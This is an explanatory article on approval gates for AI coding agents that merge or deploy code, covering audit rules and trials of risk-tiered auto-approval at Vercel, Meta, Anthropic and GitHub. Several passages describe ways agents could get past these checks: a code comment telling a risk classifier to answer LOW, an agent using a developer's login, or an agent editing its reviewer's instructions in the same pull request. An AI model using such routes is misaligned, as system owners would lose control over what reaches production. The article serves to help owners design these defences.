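# Release-blocking criteria for AI agents that can merge, deploy or change production systems without human approval

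## How a coding agent's change reaches production

A coding agent is an AI model that carries out software tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line, a code repository and a cloud provider's interfaces. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent, Cursor and Devin. The agent harness is the software around the model that gives it its tools, permissions, instructions and memory. Some teams use an agent only to propose code, which a person then reads and accepts. Others also let it approve changes, merge them into the shared code, start deployments or alter live infrastructure. In those teams, the system's owner, who is the person or team accountable for the system and the rules for changing it, must decide when a release should stop.

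*Canarying Releases*, a chapter on release practice from Google, reports that most incidents in the company's experience begin when someone pushes out a new program or configuration. Software teams therefore put changes through a series of controls before they reach the public, and agents now either go through these controls or bypass them.

### From task to rollback

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to correct a rounding error in its discounts. The agent starts a branch, a separate version of the code where its edits affect nobody else. It changes a few files there, runs the tests it finds and saves the result. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that the hosting platform holds for checks and review.

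The pull request triggers the continuous integration and continuous deployment (CI/CD) pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and deploy code. The owner can make some of the test runs required checks, which must succeed before the platform allows the merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* states that a skipped or "neutral" check also satisfies this requirement. The owner can also require the branch to contain the latest shared code before its tests count, because two changes that pass separately may fail together. A merge queue automates this by testing each waiting change on top of those ahead of it.

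The pull request then needs as many approving reviews as the repository owner requires, which may include one from a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the code. This requirement is based on separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. If the agent edits the code after approval, nobody has approved the head revision (the latest version of the proposed change), but GitHub discards the old approval only if the repository owner has turned that option on.

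Merging adds the change to a shared branch, often the one the team releases from. A person can do this manually. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes auto-merge, in which the platform merges the change as soon as all required reviews and checks have passed.

Deployment installs the merged code on production systems, the ones that serve customers. The owner can add another release gate at this step, a point in the pipeline that a change cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. A condition is blocking if failing to meet it stops the release rather than only printing a warning. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes several kinds of gate. The owner can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve, and can bar people from approving deployments they started. An outside monitoring service can also approve deployments automatically. If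 the gate requires a reviewer, the deployment job cannot read the secrets stored for production until a reviewer approves. By default, administrators can bypass both GitHub's merge rules and its deployment rules.

The shop can release the change to a few customers first. In a canary release, a small share of traffic goes to the new version while the rest stays on the old one, and the team or the pipeline compares the two before expanding the release. In an example from Google, the new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, instead of the 20% a full release would produce.

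If the canary does much worse than the old version, the usual response is a rollback, which returns production to an earlier working state. A revert instead cancels an earlier code change with a new one, which has to go through the pipeline like any other. Without a rollback, the team in Google's example must find the defect, patch it and deploy again while customers are still getting errors.

### Three routes into production

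How much of that path an agent has to follow depends on what the agent can do.

In some repositories, merging a change also deploys it. Manji (2026) reports in *Who Approved This?* that every push to the production branch deploys automatically at Bashi AI, the London fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. An agent that can merge into that branch can therefore release changes, even without explicit permission to deploy. Any condition the owner wants met before customers see a change has to be enforced at the merge.

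An agent can also trigger the pipeline itself. *Hooks as approval gates*, a guide from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, uses an insurer's customer portal as its example. The agent has separate commands for releasing to the development, staging (a rehearsal copy) and production environments. Before any of these commands runs, a script called a hook allows it, blocks it or asks the person at the keyboard for approval.

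- Development releases go straight through.
- Staging releases need a yes from the person running the session, unless they come from the pipeline on the main branch, where the approved merge already counts as the approval.
- Production releases stay blocked until a release manager has approved a change ticket for that exact version.

The arrangement depends, as Anthropic points out, on the agent having no way to write to the ticket records that the script reads.

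The shortest route is a production credential, which is a key, token or role that lets its holder change live systems. An agent with one can edit a customer database or delete a server directly. Because there is no pull request, required checks don't run and reviewers aren't notified. There is also no new version to try on 5% of traffic. Slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent with production credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". It works out which records to change, what to put in them, whom to notify and how to undo the result only after it has started running.

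An agent can also get a credential that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic warns that, by default, a command Claude Code runs inside its sandbox (a restricted space meant to contain it) can read most of the machine, including the files where developers keep their login keys for servers and Amazon's cloud. An owner who lists only the permissions they meant to grant could miss this access.

### What "without human approval" can mean

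"Without human approval" covers three situations, and one often occurs without the others: nobody reviewed the code, an automated account or the platform performed the merge, or nobody accepted this particular change before it went in.

Who performs the merge probably matters less than who reviews the change and who decides to merge it. Even for ordinary release engineering with no AI involved, Google recommends that computers rather than humans carry out deployments. A person who reads a change, approves it and lets auto-merge complete the merge has still reviewed the change and made the decision. If they instead click "merge" on forty agent changes without opening them, they have reviewed nothing, and it is debatable whether they have decided anything.

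Published counts vary widely, largely because they measure different things. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructs the histories of 29,585 pull requests from public GitHub repositories involving coding tools from OpenAI, GitHub, Cognition (Devin), Cursor and Anthropic. More than nine in ten date from the second and third quarters of 2025, so most of the data is over a year old. The paper labels the account that executed each merge the "approver". In 54 cases that account was automated, usually a generic bot rather than the coding agent itself.

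The study's figure of 0.07% covers only 21 of those 54 merges, the ones with no recorded review phase, as a share of all 29,585 pull requests. In the other 33, a person had completed a review before the bot merged, so the bot only carried out what a human had accepted. All 54 merges make up 0.18% of the pull requests, or 0.24% of those that were merged, the denominator Chung and Hassan use for the 54.

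Even in those 21 cases, the agent may not have decided on its own to merge. A person may have set up auto-merge to follow passing checks, or waived a rule once. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 0.07% as an upper bound in their results, but their discussion later refers to it as "autonomous merges", which the data don't establish. The bound also covers only merges by accounts that the platform flags as bots or whose names contain a word such as "copilot" or "claude". An agent that works through a developer's own login, as agents at Bashi AI did, counts as a human.

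In the same dataset, automation executed about 0.2% of merges, but most changes had no recorded review. Of the 20,857 pull requests from OpenAI's tools, 76.5% were resolved directly, with no recorded review phase. Those roughly 16,000 pull requests make up more than half of the whole sample. The test for a review phase is lenient, since a request for review is enough to start one.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), part of an index of agents' public activity, found that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged from 7 May to 5 June 2026 had no human reviewer. A newer snapshot, Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), put the share at 54.5% of 268 for mid-July to mid-August. These two figures don't establish a trend, because each has a sampling error of about six percentage points and the later one includes ZCode, an agent missing from the earlier table, with a review rate of only 13.3%. Review rates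 differ more between agents than between the two dates. In the later snapshot, 79.5% of Copilot's pull requests had a human reviewer, compared with 32% each for Codex and Devin.

A high merge rate with a low review rate does not establish that the agent merges its own work, although Amplifying suggests it does. Amplifying counts a pull request as reviewed only when a human other than its author appears on it as a reviewer. If a developer opens a pull request from their own account, reads every line the agent wrote and merges it, the pull request is still counted as having "no human reviewer". Amplifying's *Methodology* notes that its merge rates include developers merging their own work in solo repositories. The data also exclude private repositories, where many companies keep the code that runs their business.

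| Source | Count | Share | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Hassan | 54 | 0.24% | merged pull requests (roughly 22,500) | an automated account executed the merge |
| Chung and Hassan | 54 | 0.18% | all 29,585 pull requests | the same merges |
| Chung and Hassan | 21 | 0.07% | all 29,585 pull requests | an automated account merged, with no recorded review phase |
| Amplifying | about 102 | 44.3% | 230 merged agent pull requests | no reviewer who was human and not the author |
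| Amplifying | about 146 | 54.5% | 268 merged agent pull requests | the same, two months later |

None of these numbers measures how often changes were merged without a person deciding to merge them, because platform logs show which account executed a merge but don't separately record the decision behind it.

### Two release decisions

An owner decides separately whether to give an agent release authority and whether to release each change the agent makes. The first decision applies to a specific model, in a specific harness, with specific permissions. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes Copilot's ability to approve pull requests as off by default. An administrator who turns it on has made the first decision, and the second arises with every pull request that Copilot then approves.

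An agent's record over several hundred tasks helps show whether it should have authority, but it is little evidence of whether today's discount fix is sound, because a reliable agent can still write a bad change. A passing test on the head revision is evidence that the fix is sound, but not that the agent should have authority, because an agent that should never have had it can still write a harmless change.

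In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) use "authority transfer" to mean the standing decision to delegate operational decisions to an agent under stated constraints and with some means of recourse. They distinguish two kinds of authority. Data-plane authority covers local interventions, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline's configuration, the deployment policy and the approval gates. Editing the definition of a required check affects every later change, whereas correcting the discount code affects only one. Among the publicly documented systems they examined, they found none that delegates control-plane authority without human approval, though their evidence comes partly from vendors' own documentation. They worry about gradual escalation, in which each small extension of authority looks reasonable by itself but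 the extensions together move control of releases from people to agents.

If an owner writes a rule that lets an agent merge spelling corrections without review, a person has still decided to allow those merges, but only once and for the whole class of changes. Whether that is enough depends on how accurately the rule identifies spelling corrections.

Before either decision can have a definite answer, the owner has to define five things:

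- Review: who or what must examine a change, and how independent that examiner must be of whoever wrote it.
- Audit evidence: what the records must later establish about who prepared, examined, accepted and released the change.
- Test evidence: which checks must pass, on which revision, and who may alter them.
- Rollback: how the team returns production to a working state, how fast, and which effects it cannot undo.
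- Production authorization: which people and which machine identities may change live systems, by which route, and who can withdraw that power.

Practitioners disagree about how much of this needs a person's approval. Some want a person to approve every production release, as the release manager does in Anthropic's insurance example. Others reserve human approval for high-risk changes and sort the rest into risk tiers, which are classes of changes that share the same release conditions. AWS guidance, for example, divides agent actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve" according to their impact and reversibility. A third group would let machines review and release ordinary changes and recover from bad ones, while people set the boundaries and step in when the system crosses them. *From AI Code to Trusted Software*, by the consultancy 8th Light, places this arrangement at the far end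 of its scale of autonomy.

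## The case for a person approving every release

People who want human approval for every production release often argue from accountability. If the online shop's discount fix overcharges customers, someone has to explain why it went out, decide what the shop owes those customers and change the practice that let it through. An agent can write an explanation, but nobody can hold the agent accountable for it. Naming a responsible person after the incident isn't enough, because someone who had no chance to refuse the release can only take the blame. The argument therefore supports approval before release by a named person who understands the release and has the power to stop it.

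A second person may also see what the author missed. An agent that has misunderstood the shop's discount rules will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding, and those tests will pass. Auditors have long wanted a second person involved to guard against fraud. According to *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, the core idea of separation of duties is that no employee should be able both to commit and to conceal an error or fraud in the course of normal work. An agent that writes the change, the tests and the summary can conceal an error without intending to, because it has produced most of what a later reader would use to find that error.

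The remaining argument is that nobody can list every harmful change in advance. Any rule that exempts some changes from approval has to describe them beforehand, by file, size or type. Suppose the discount fix alters one line in a rounding function that the shop's tax report also uses. The change looks very safe judging by its size and apparent purpose, but a person who knows about the tax report might stop it, even though no rule covers this case.

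The value of having a person approve every release depends on how often reviewers catch harmful changes. Suppose one change in 5,000 would do serious harm, reviewers catch a quarter of those, and each review costs £50 in staff time. The company then pays for 20,000 reviews, or £1 million, for each harmful change it stops. A bank might pay that to protect its ledger, but a shop probably wouldn't to protect its discount page. If reviewers catch almost no harmful changes, the price is too high for any company.

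### How teams apply it

Anthropic's lesson *CI/CD integration and deployment* continues the insurer example. It has the agent prepare the production release and "act up to the production gate", which only the release manager can open.

The lesson gives the agent three deployment tools (release, status and rollback), with a separate server and access token for each environment. Claude Code's permission rules can name a server and a tool but not the details of a request, so with a single shared server they couldn't treat staging and production differently. The list of pre-approved tools in production includes status and rollback but not release, so a release can go through only if the hook allows it. If the hook fails to run, Claude Code blocks the release.

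Rollback stays on the list because the organization has approved the procedure in advance and rehearses it in staging. A person therefore approves every release, but not every change to production. The exception makes sense when customers are getting errors and the release manager is asleep. Anthropic presents this as guidance with a worked example and gives no results from companies that follow it.

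Perl and Price (2026), in *How we deploy safely to production every day*, describe how people approve every release at QA Wolf, a company that sells automated testing. QA Wolf releases once a day and requires the same two approvals whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A product engineer checks the code and approves the release's pull request. An infrastructure administrator then approves the deployment if it is safe to change production at that moment. Urgent fixes skip the daily queue but still need the administrator's approval.

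The team responsible for that weekday also chooses an owner for each release. The owner stays with the release until it ships, even if that takes several days. Perl and Price point out that the owner didn't write most of the release, and that often no person did. The owner is responsible for the decision to release, which is a narrower responsibility than being responsible for the code.

GitHub applies separation of duties to the person who gives the agent its task. In repositories that require approvals, a developer who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else must approve too, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the restriction "ensures an independent review before merge". The rule treats the requester much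 like an author, which seems right, since a mistaken request can produce code that looks correct to the person who made it. An older GitHub setting similarly lets administrators stop automated workflows from approving pull requests, so that a developer can't use a script as the second reviewer.

GitHub has also made human approval easier to remove. By default, a person must approve before automated workflows run on Copilot's changes, because those workflows may have access to secrets. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators drop that step, which GitHub says slows down testing. The newer option goes further by letting approvals from Copilot's reviewer count toward the required number, although administrators can limit this to chosen file paths. GitHub mentions no exception for pull requests written by Copilot's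 coding agent. If there is none, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that Copilot both wrote and approved, even though approval from the developer who requested the change would still not count.

### What the rules require

Supporters of universal human approval often cite audit standards and financial regulation. Most of those texts require less than a human approver.

SOC 2 is an audit report that software companies show to customers as evidence of their controls. Auditors prepare it using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Criterion CC8.1 in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to authorize, test, approve and implement changes, among other steps, to meet its objectives. The AICPA's guidance on this criterion, called points of focus, includes a process "to approve system changes prior to implementation".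 Neither the criterion nor the guidance specifies who approves a change, or requires the approver to be someone other than its author.

The AICPA revised the points of focus for its Trust Services Criteria in 2022 without changing the criteria themselves (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The audit firm Wolf & Company, in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, interprets the revision to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists two new points on change management, about software patches and resilience, so the separation of duties that Wolf & Company describes presumably comes from a reworded existing point. EY also reports the AICPA's reminder that whether a point of focus applies depends on the case.

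In practice, auditors may still expect two people. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, also from an audit firm, describes four ways to involve at least two people in every code change. Three are enforced peer review, enforced approval before deployment, and keeping developers from releasing to production at all. The fourth is an alert when code changes or deploys, which can involve a second person without delaying the release. Manji likewise notes that CC8.1 doesn't prescribe two-person review, so Bashi AI was making its own commitment when it chose approval by a non-author as the evidence it would offer its auditor.

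The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card payments. The current version is 4.0.1, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*. Requirement 6.5.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, says that every change to production systems must have a reason, a record of its security impact, testing, a way to return to a secure state and "documented change approval by authorized parties". It doesn't state that those parties must be human or independent of the change's author.

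Requirement 6.5.4 separates pre-production roles from production roles. According to Securitm's published copy of version 4.0, one person on a small team can hold both roles if extra controls, such as separate accounts, preserve accountability. PCI DSS covers custom code review elsewhere, so an owner shouldn't conclude from these two requirements that a machine's approval is enough.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU face a stricter rule. Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) covers all changes to software, hardware and security settings. Firms must ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. The preamble cites conflicts of interest as a reason and warns that changes carry risk "regardless of their scale", which is similar to the argument about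 harms that nobody can list.

On its plain meaning, Article 17 bars a developer who asks an agent for a change from being the only one to approve it. It is less clear whether a colleague on the same team could approve the change, because the article separates functions rather than individuals. The article doesn't expressly require a human approver, so a bank could argue that an AI reviewer run by its risk department is an independent function, though a supervisor might not accept that argument. Article 17 also lets a firm assess and approve emergency changes after making them.

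Only SLSA, a voluntary framework for securing the software supply chain, explicitly requires people to approve changes. Level 4, the highest level of its *Source* requirements, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human authorized by the organization. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final revision, so edits made during review need review as well.

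Under SLSA, two people must review a change that an agent uploads under its own identity, because the agent isn't a trusted person. If a developer uploads the agent's work as their own, one other reviewer is enough. Giving agents separate accounts therefore makes the records more accurate but requires an extra reviewer.

SLSA lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, from two-person review. The robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and the organization must prevent any single person from influencing its identity or codebase. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompts would fit that description poorly. The two-person review requirement also applies to merging rather than deployment, and SLSA's three lower levels don't require code review.

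| Rule | Human approver? | Independent approver? | Controlled process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Not specified | Not in the criterion, though Wolf & Company find it in the 2022 guidance | Yes |
| PCI DSS, 6.5.1 and 6.5.4 | Not specified | Separate roles, which one person may hold in a small team | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2024/1774, Article 17 | Not specified | Yes, between functions | Yes |
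| SLSA Source, Level 4 | Yes, two people | Yes, two different people | Yes, with exemptions for trusted robots |

A rule that doesn't mention humans doesn't necessarily allow machines to give approval. The terms "approves" and "authorized parties" were probably written with human approvers in mind, and an auditor may read them that way. But outside SLSA, the texts don't clearly require a person to approve every release, so an owner who wants that will mostly have to defend it on its merits.

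### When approval becomes a click

The main objection is that people can't keep up. Perl and Price argue that review used to work because a person could read what another person had written. They say agents now write faster than anyone can read, and that adding reviewers doesn't solve this. An engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that re-approving a change after a routine branch update took "close to zero effort". So little effort is reasonable when the code hasn't changed, but the platform records the same kind of approval when the code has changed.

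If most approvals are like that, every part of the case is weaker. The approver notices nothing the author missed and has no real chance of stopping an unusual change. The company has a name on the record, but that person didn't know what they were releasing. The approval may even do harm if the developer who requested the change checks it less carefully because a colleague will review it.

Supporters can reply that weak approvals are a reason to ask for fewer of them and prepare each one better. As one possible model, QA Wolf runs about 400 automated tests of complete user journeys on each release. If a test fails, the system runs it twice more under different conditions and reports a bug only if all three attempts fail. It then ranks the bugs by priority, and the serious ones block the release. The owner gets a short list and works out whether each bug is real, whether this release caused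 it and who will fix it. Software also collects the release notes, including anything that needs attention during the rollout. Copilot's assessment of whether a pull request is ready could also be used to prepare for a human decision.

A team that does this also needs to define what an approval means, as Manji recommends. According to one engineer, an approval at Bashi AI meant that a person had checked the review agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every line.

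Fewer approvals mean each one covers more code. Before QA Wolf added a Friday release, Monday's release contained four days of changes. The company merges only a few hundred pull requests a quarter, or about three to eight per daily release. At a company that merges several hundred a day, a person approving a single daily release would be deciding almost entirely from a summary.

A person who approves a batch on good evidence can still answer for releasing it, but relying on a prepared list weakens the argument that an approver will catch unlisted harm. The list covers only what a person or tool checked for, and the approver was supposed to notice everything else. Both of the Bashi AI engineers Manji surveyed said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. To do that, an approver needs time to open changes that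 no tool has flagged, and the team has to decide which releases deserve that time. Perl and Price themselves criticize teams that give every release the same manual scrutiny whatever its risk. QA Wolf still requires two people to approve each release, but it doesn't expect them to examine everything equally closely.

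## The case for human approval of high-risk changes only

If approvers already barely look at some changes, a team could stop requiring approval for them. People who favor this argue that reviewers have limited attention, that most changes carry little risk, and that a rule can identify the changes that need human review. For example, a reviewer who no longer has to open thirty pull requests about button colors has time to read a change to the login code.

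*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each change at Meta by how likely it is to cause a production incident. In the paper's example, the 10% of changes that are flagged include 60% of those that cause incidents. Under the earlier assumptions, one change in 5,000 is seriously harmful, and each review costs £50 and has a 25% chance of catching a harmful change. Reviewing 50,000 changes, ten of them harmful, would then cost £2.5 million and stop 2.5 harmful changes on average. Reviewing only the flagged 10%, which would include six of the harmful changes, would cost £250,000 and stop 1.5 on average.

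The cost of stopping each harmful change falls from £1 million to about £167,000, but one more harmful change gets through. To stop as many as before, reviewers would have to catch about 42% of the harmful changes they see instead of 25%. That may be achievable, since the company could pay reviewers to spend three times as long on each flagged change and still spend less than a third of the original sum. But four of the ten harmful changes would never reach a reviewer. The argument depends on whether reviewers do better with fewer changes to read, and on how many dangerous changes the rule labels as safe.

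### How Vercel sorts its changes

Vercel, which hosts websites and sells tools for building them, describes a trial of requiring human approval only for high-risk changes in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published in April 2026. The trial covered a repository that holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboard, and gets more than 400 pull requests a week. Before the trial, every pull request needed a person's approval, and the average wait between being ready for review and merging was 29 hours. Reviewers approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that most reviews caught nothing, although a reviewer who carefully reads a sound change may also leave no comment.

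Google's Gemini model now reads each pull request's title, description and code changes and labels it HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers interface changes, styling, tests, documentation, switched-off features, and refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does.

The model must first copy out lines from the change as evidence, then explain its reasoning, summarize the change and finally give the label. A language model produces each word based on the words before it, so this order makes it collect evidence before choosing a label. In Vercel's example, the evidence is one line that sets a color to gray, and the label is LOW. The order makes the model less likely to rely on a reassuring title, but it can't ensure that the quoted lines are the ones that matter.

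Two hard rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and a change to a protected path always needs a person's approval. The model still labels pull requests from authors Vercel doesn't trust, such as first-time contributors and placeholder accounts, but a person has to approve them. This restriction is based on the account, so an agent using a trusted developer's login would presumably bypass it.

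Vercel has to consider who wrote a change because the model reads text that an attacker could write, such as a code comment telling it to answer LOW. Vercel also strips out invisible characters that could hide instructions, gives the model no tools and accepts only the two labels as output. If the model fails or returns something invalid, a person reviews the change as usual. Vercel calls this "fail-open", though security engineers would normally call it failing closed.

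Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. The model labeled every pull request, but the labels changed nothing. Vercel compared them with its own judgments and spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions.
2. Vercel's agent posted each label and its reasons on the pull request. Engineers could mark a label as incorrect, and confirmed mistakes went into the model's test set.
3. The agent's approval of a LOW change began to satisfy the review requirement. HIGH changes got a warning and still needed a person. Authors could still ask for a review of anything.

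Before the trial began, Vercel decided to end it if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if sentiment in the team was negative. Setting limits in advance makes bad results harder to explain away, but 5.1% is a loose limit for low-risk changes. Vercel reverted 0.39% of the LOW changes that people reviewed during the trial, so the rate for unreviewed ones could have been about 13 times as high without crossing the limit.

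### What the trial found

Vercel merged 671 LOW-risk pull requests without human review and reverted none of them, compared with two reverts among the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel calculates that this result is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6% for unreviewed changes. The unreviewed changes merged in a median of half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for the reviewed ones. More merges happened in the evening and at weekends, when fewer people may be around to notice a problem.

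The 671 changes are 57% of the 1,184 LOW pull requests, so they were a smaller share of all pull requests. The headline figure of 58% therefore doesn't come from these counts and probably describes a later period. Vercel also writes that its agent "reviews and merges" these changes, but in its account of the third phase, the agent only approves them and engineers seem to choose when to merge.

Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes its control group, but each change's author chose whether to seek review. Authors probably sought it more often when they were unsure, which would make the reviewed group riskier to begin with. Similar revert rates could then mean that review was useless, or that it made a riskier group about as safe as the unreviewed one. Vercel could have distinguished these explanations by requiring review for a random half of the LOW changes.

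Revert counts also miss silent defects. If an unreviewed change made the online shop overcharge customers by a penny, the error might go unnoticed for months, and whoever found it might fix it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Vercel reports that reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of LOW pull requests, which suggests that they did find things to correct. If that is a share of all 1,184, they sent back about 11 of the 513 they reviewed, or 2%. At the same rate, they would have sent back about 14 of the unreviewed ones. The number that needed correcting is probably lower, because authors likely sought review for the more doubtful changes, and some requests may have concerned only style.

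The trial also gave some evidence on whether reviewers do better with less to read. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large HIGH changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews raising security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. However, Vercel's measure of rubber-stamping on HIGH changes fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

The rise in security concerns may not support the argument, though it looks like the best evidence for it, because Vercel attributes the higher figure to "stage 2". If that means the second phase, every change still needed a person's approval at the time, so the visible labels would be a likelier cause than the lighter workload. Another team could then get the same benefit by showing reviewers the labels and still requiring approval for every change.

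The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model labeled it HIGH, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. Vercel fairly counts this as a success for the classifier, but human approval, which is the main safeguard under this arrangement for the changes most likely to do damage, failed. An owner who adopts risk tiers has good reason to require a further safeguard for the top tier, such as a canary release or a rehearsed rollback.

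### Dangerous changes labeled LOW

Vercel's model labeled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH. It labeled the other 8% and 7% LOW, and these would get automatic approval unless a hard rule or the author exclusion applied. Some of these may have been harmless. Vercel doesn't report how many security changes there were or who classified them as such.

Vercel says it tuned the model to err toward HIGH, because an unnecessary review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. The published error rates don't reflect this. The model labeled only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes HIGH, so it erred far less often on these than on security changes. A very cautious model would probably err more often on styling and documentation than on security, though Vercel gives no rates for refactors, where unnecessary HIGH labels seem more likely.

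The model also defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the changed code. This is reasonable for a spelling correction in the documentation, but it can miss risks outside the changed code. In the earlier example of a rounding function that the shop's tax report also uses, the changed line contains nothing about tax for the model to quote, so the model could follow its instructions and still label the change LOW.

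The risk in a change can come from code outside the edited lines. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes an example from Customer.io, which sends messages to customers on behalf of other companies. A developer needed to send a user's ID and two facts about their activity to an outside service, and reused an existing data object to do it. Because of a definition elsewhere in the code, that object also held the user's name and email address, and the service stored everything it received. The tests passed, but an AI reviewer followed the data through the code, found the leak and sent the change to a person. A classifier limited to the changed lines would have had little evidence of the leak.

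Meta reverses Vercel's default, so a change goes to a person unless it passes every stage. For most AI-written changes, these stages are:

- Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley law on financial reporting.
- The risk score must normally place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from an approved source with a good record.
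- A language model must put every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

Even then, the change waits for a set period in which a person can reject it. Meta also considers where a change came from. Many of its AI-written changes follow a runbook, a standard set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes qualify for automatic merging only after the runbook has a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts. One large division is less strict and effectively skips the risk score for changes written by bots.

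Meta's system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that its changes have a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But the system selects low-risk changes, so its rates should be lower even if the automated review adds nothing. The rates also cover everything the system reviewed, including about 204,000 changes that it didn't merge. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random and that reverts and incidents don't capture every harm. They also say that changes remained safe when Meta widened eligibility from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. But they give only overall rates for the rollout, so readers can't tell whether incidents became more common afterwards.

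Ona applies a similar default. Stark describes a policy under which an AI agent approves only changes that meet every criterion for low risk, including that the change does not alter audit logging or monitoring. A person always clicks the merge button, and Ona treats that click as the approval event for SOC 2.

The choice of default also affects what an attacker can achieve. Vercel says that a successful attack on its classifier would, at worst, get one low-risk pull request approved. That seems wrong, since such an attack would aim to get a high-risk change labeled LOW. The protected paths and the author exclusion limit the damage, because a persuasive comment in the code can't alter either.

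### Sorting changes by location

An owner can also decide in advance which parts of the code need human approval, without asking a model to judge each change. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026), by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes how the company does this for its own software. Clinton reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. The company divides its code into tiers by risk and automates review according to the tier. Some entire codebases always require human approval.

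Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that a designated owner must approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Claude can review changes to the product's "outer layers" without a human reviewer. The team took more than six months to get there, starting with human review of everything and removing it for particular files once Claude's reviews seemed to catch every problem in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to a test set, so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch it.

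"Every problem" can only mean those the team knew about. Once people stop reading changes to a file, they also stop finding the mistakes that would show the AI reviewer is getting worse. Anthropic addresses this by having people check a sample of automated approvals, weighted toward risky ones. It also logs the reasons for each approval. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", posting comments that a person must approve until the reviewer has earned trust. During this period, security staff try to slip malicious changes past it.

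Sampling can miss a lot when mistakes are rare. Suppose one in 200 automated approvals is wrong and people check 5% of 10,000 approvals. They would read 500 changes and find two or three of the 50 mistakes. Concentrating on risky changes should find more, but if the model that approved the changes also rates their risk, the sample will tend to leave out the changes it was most wrong about. Part of the sample should therefore be random. Clinton doesn't give the size of Anthropic's sample or the number of mistakes it finds, but he reports that the current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

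In September 2026, GitHub introduced an option to limit Copilot's approvals by file path, which is a simple version of these tiers. An owner could let Copilot's approval count for the documentation folder and require a person's approval everywhere else. A company's central administrators can also forbid Copilot's approvals in all the company's repositories. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub discards the approval.

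GitHub explains that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An agent could therefore submit work and change the instructions for reviewing it in the same pull request. The owner should require human approval for any pull request that changes those instruction files.

Copilot code review also skips some files. *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* lists dependency files such as `package-lock.json`, which records the exact versions of outside code that a project installs, and several configuration files. If an approved path contains such files, Copilot's approval could cover changes it did not review.

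A list of protected locations is easy to inspect, and text in a pull request can't change its result. But the list misses sensitive code stored anywhere else. The shop's rounding function, for example, might be in a folder of general utilities that nobody thought to protect. It therefore makes sense for Vercel to use a fixed list for code that the team knows is sensitive and a model for everything else. This combination would be safer if the model sent a change to a person whenever it couldn't establish that the change was harmless.

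### Intercom's 19% and other companies' figures

Clinton supports Anthropic's approach by citing Intercom, which sells customer-service software. He writes that Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell 35%. A reader could easily conclude that automatic approval reduced the downtime.

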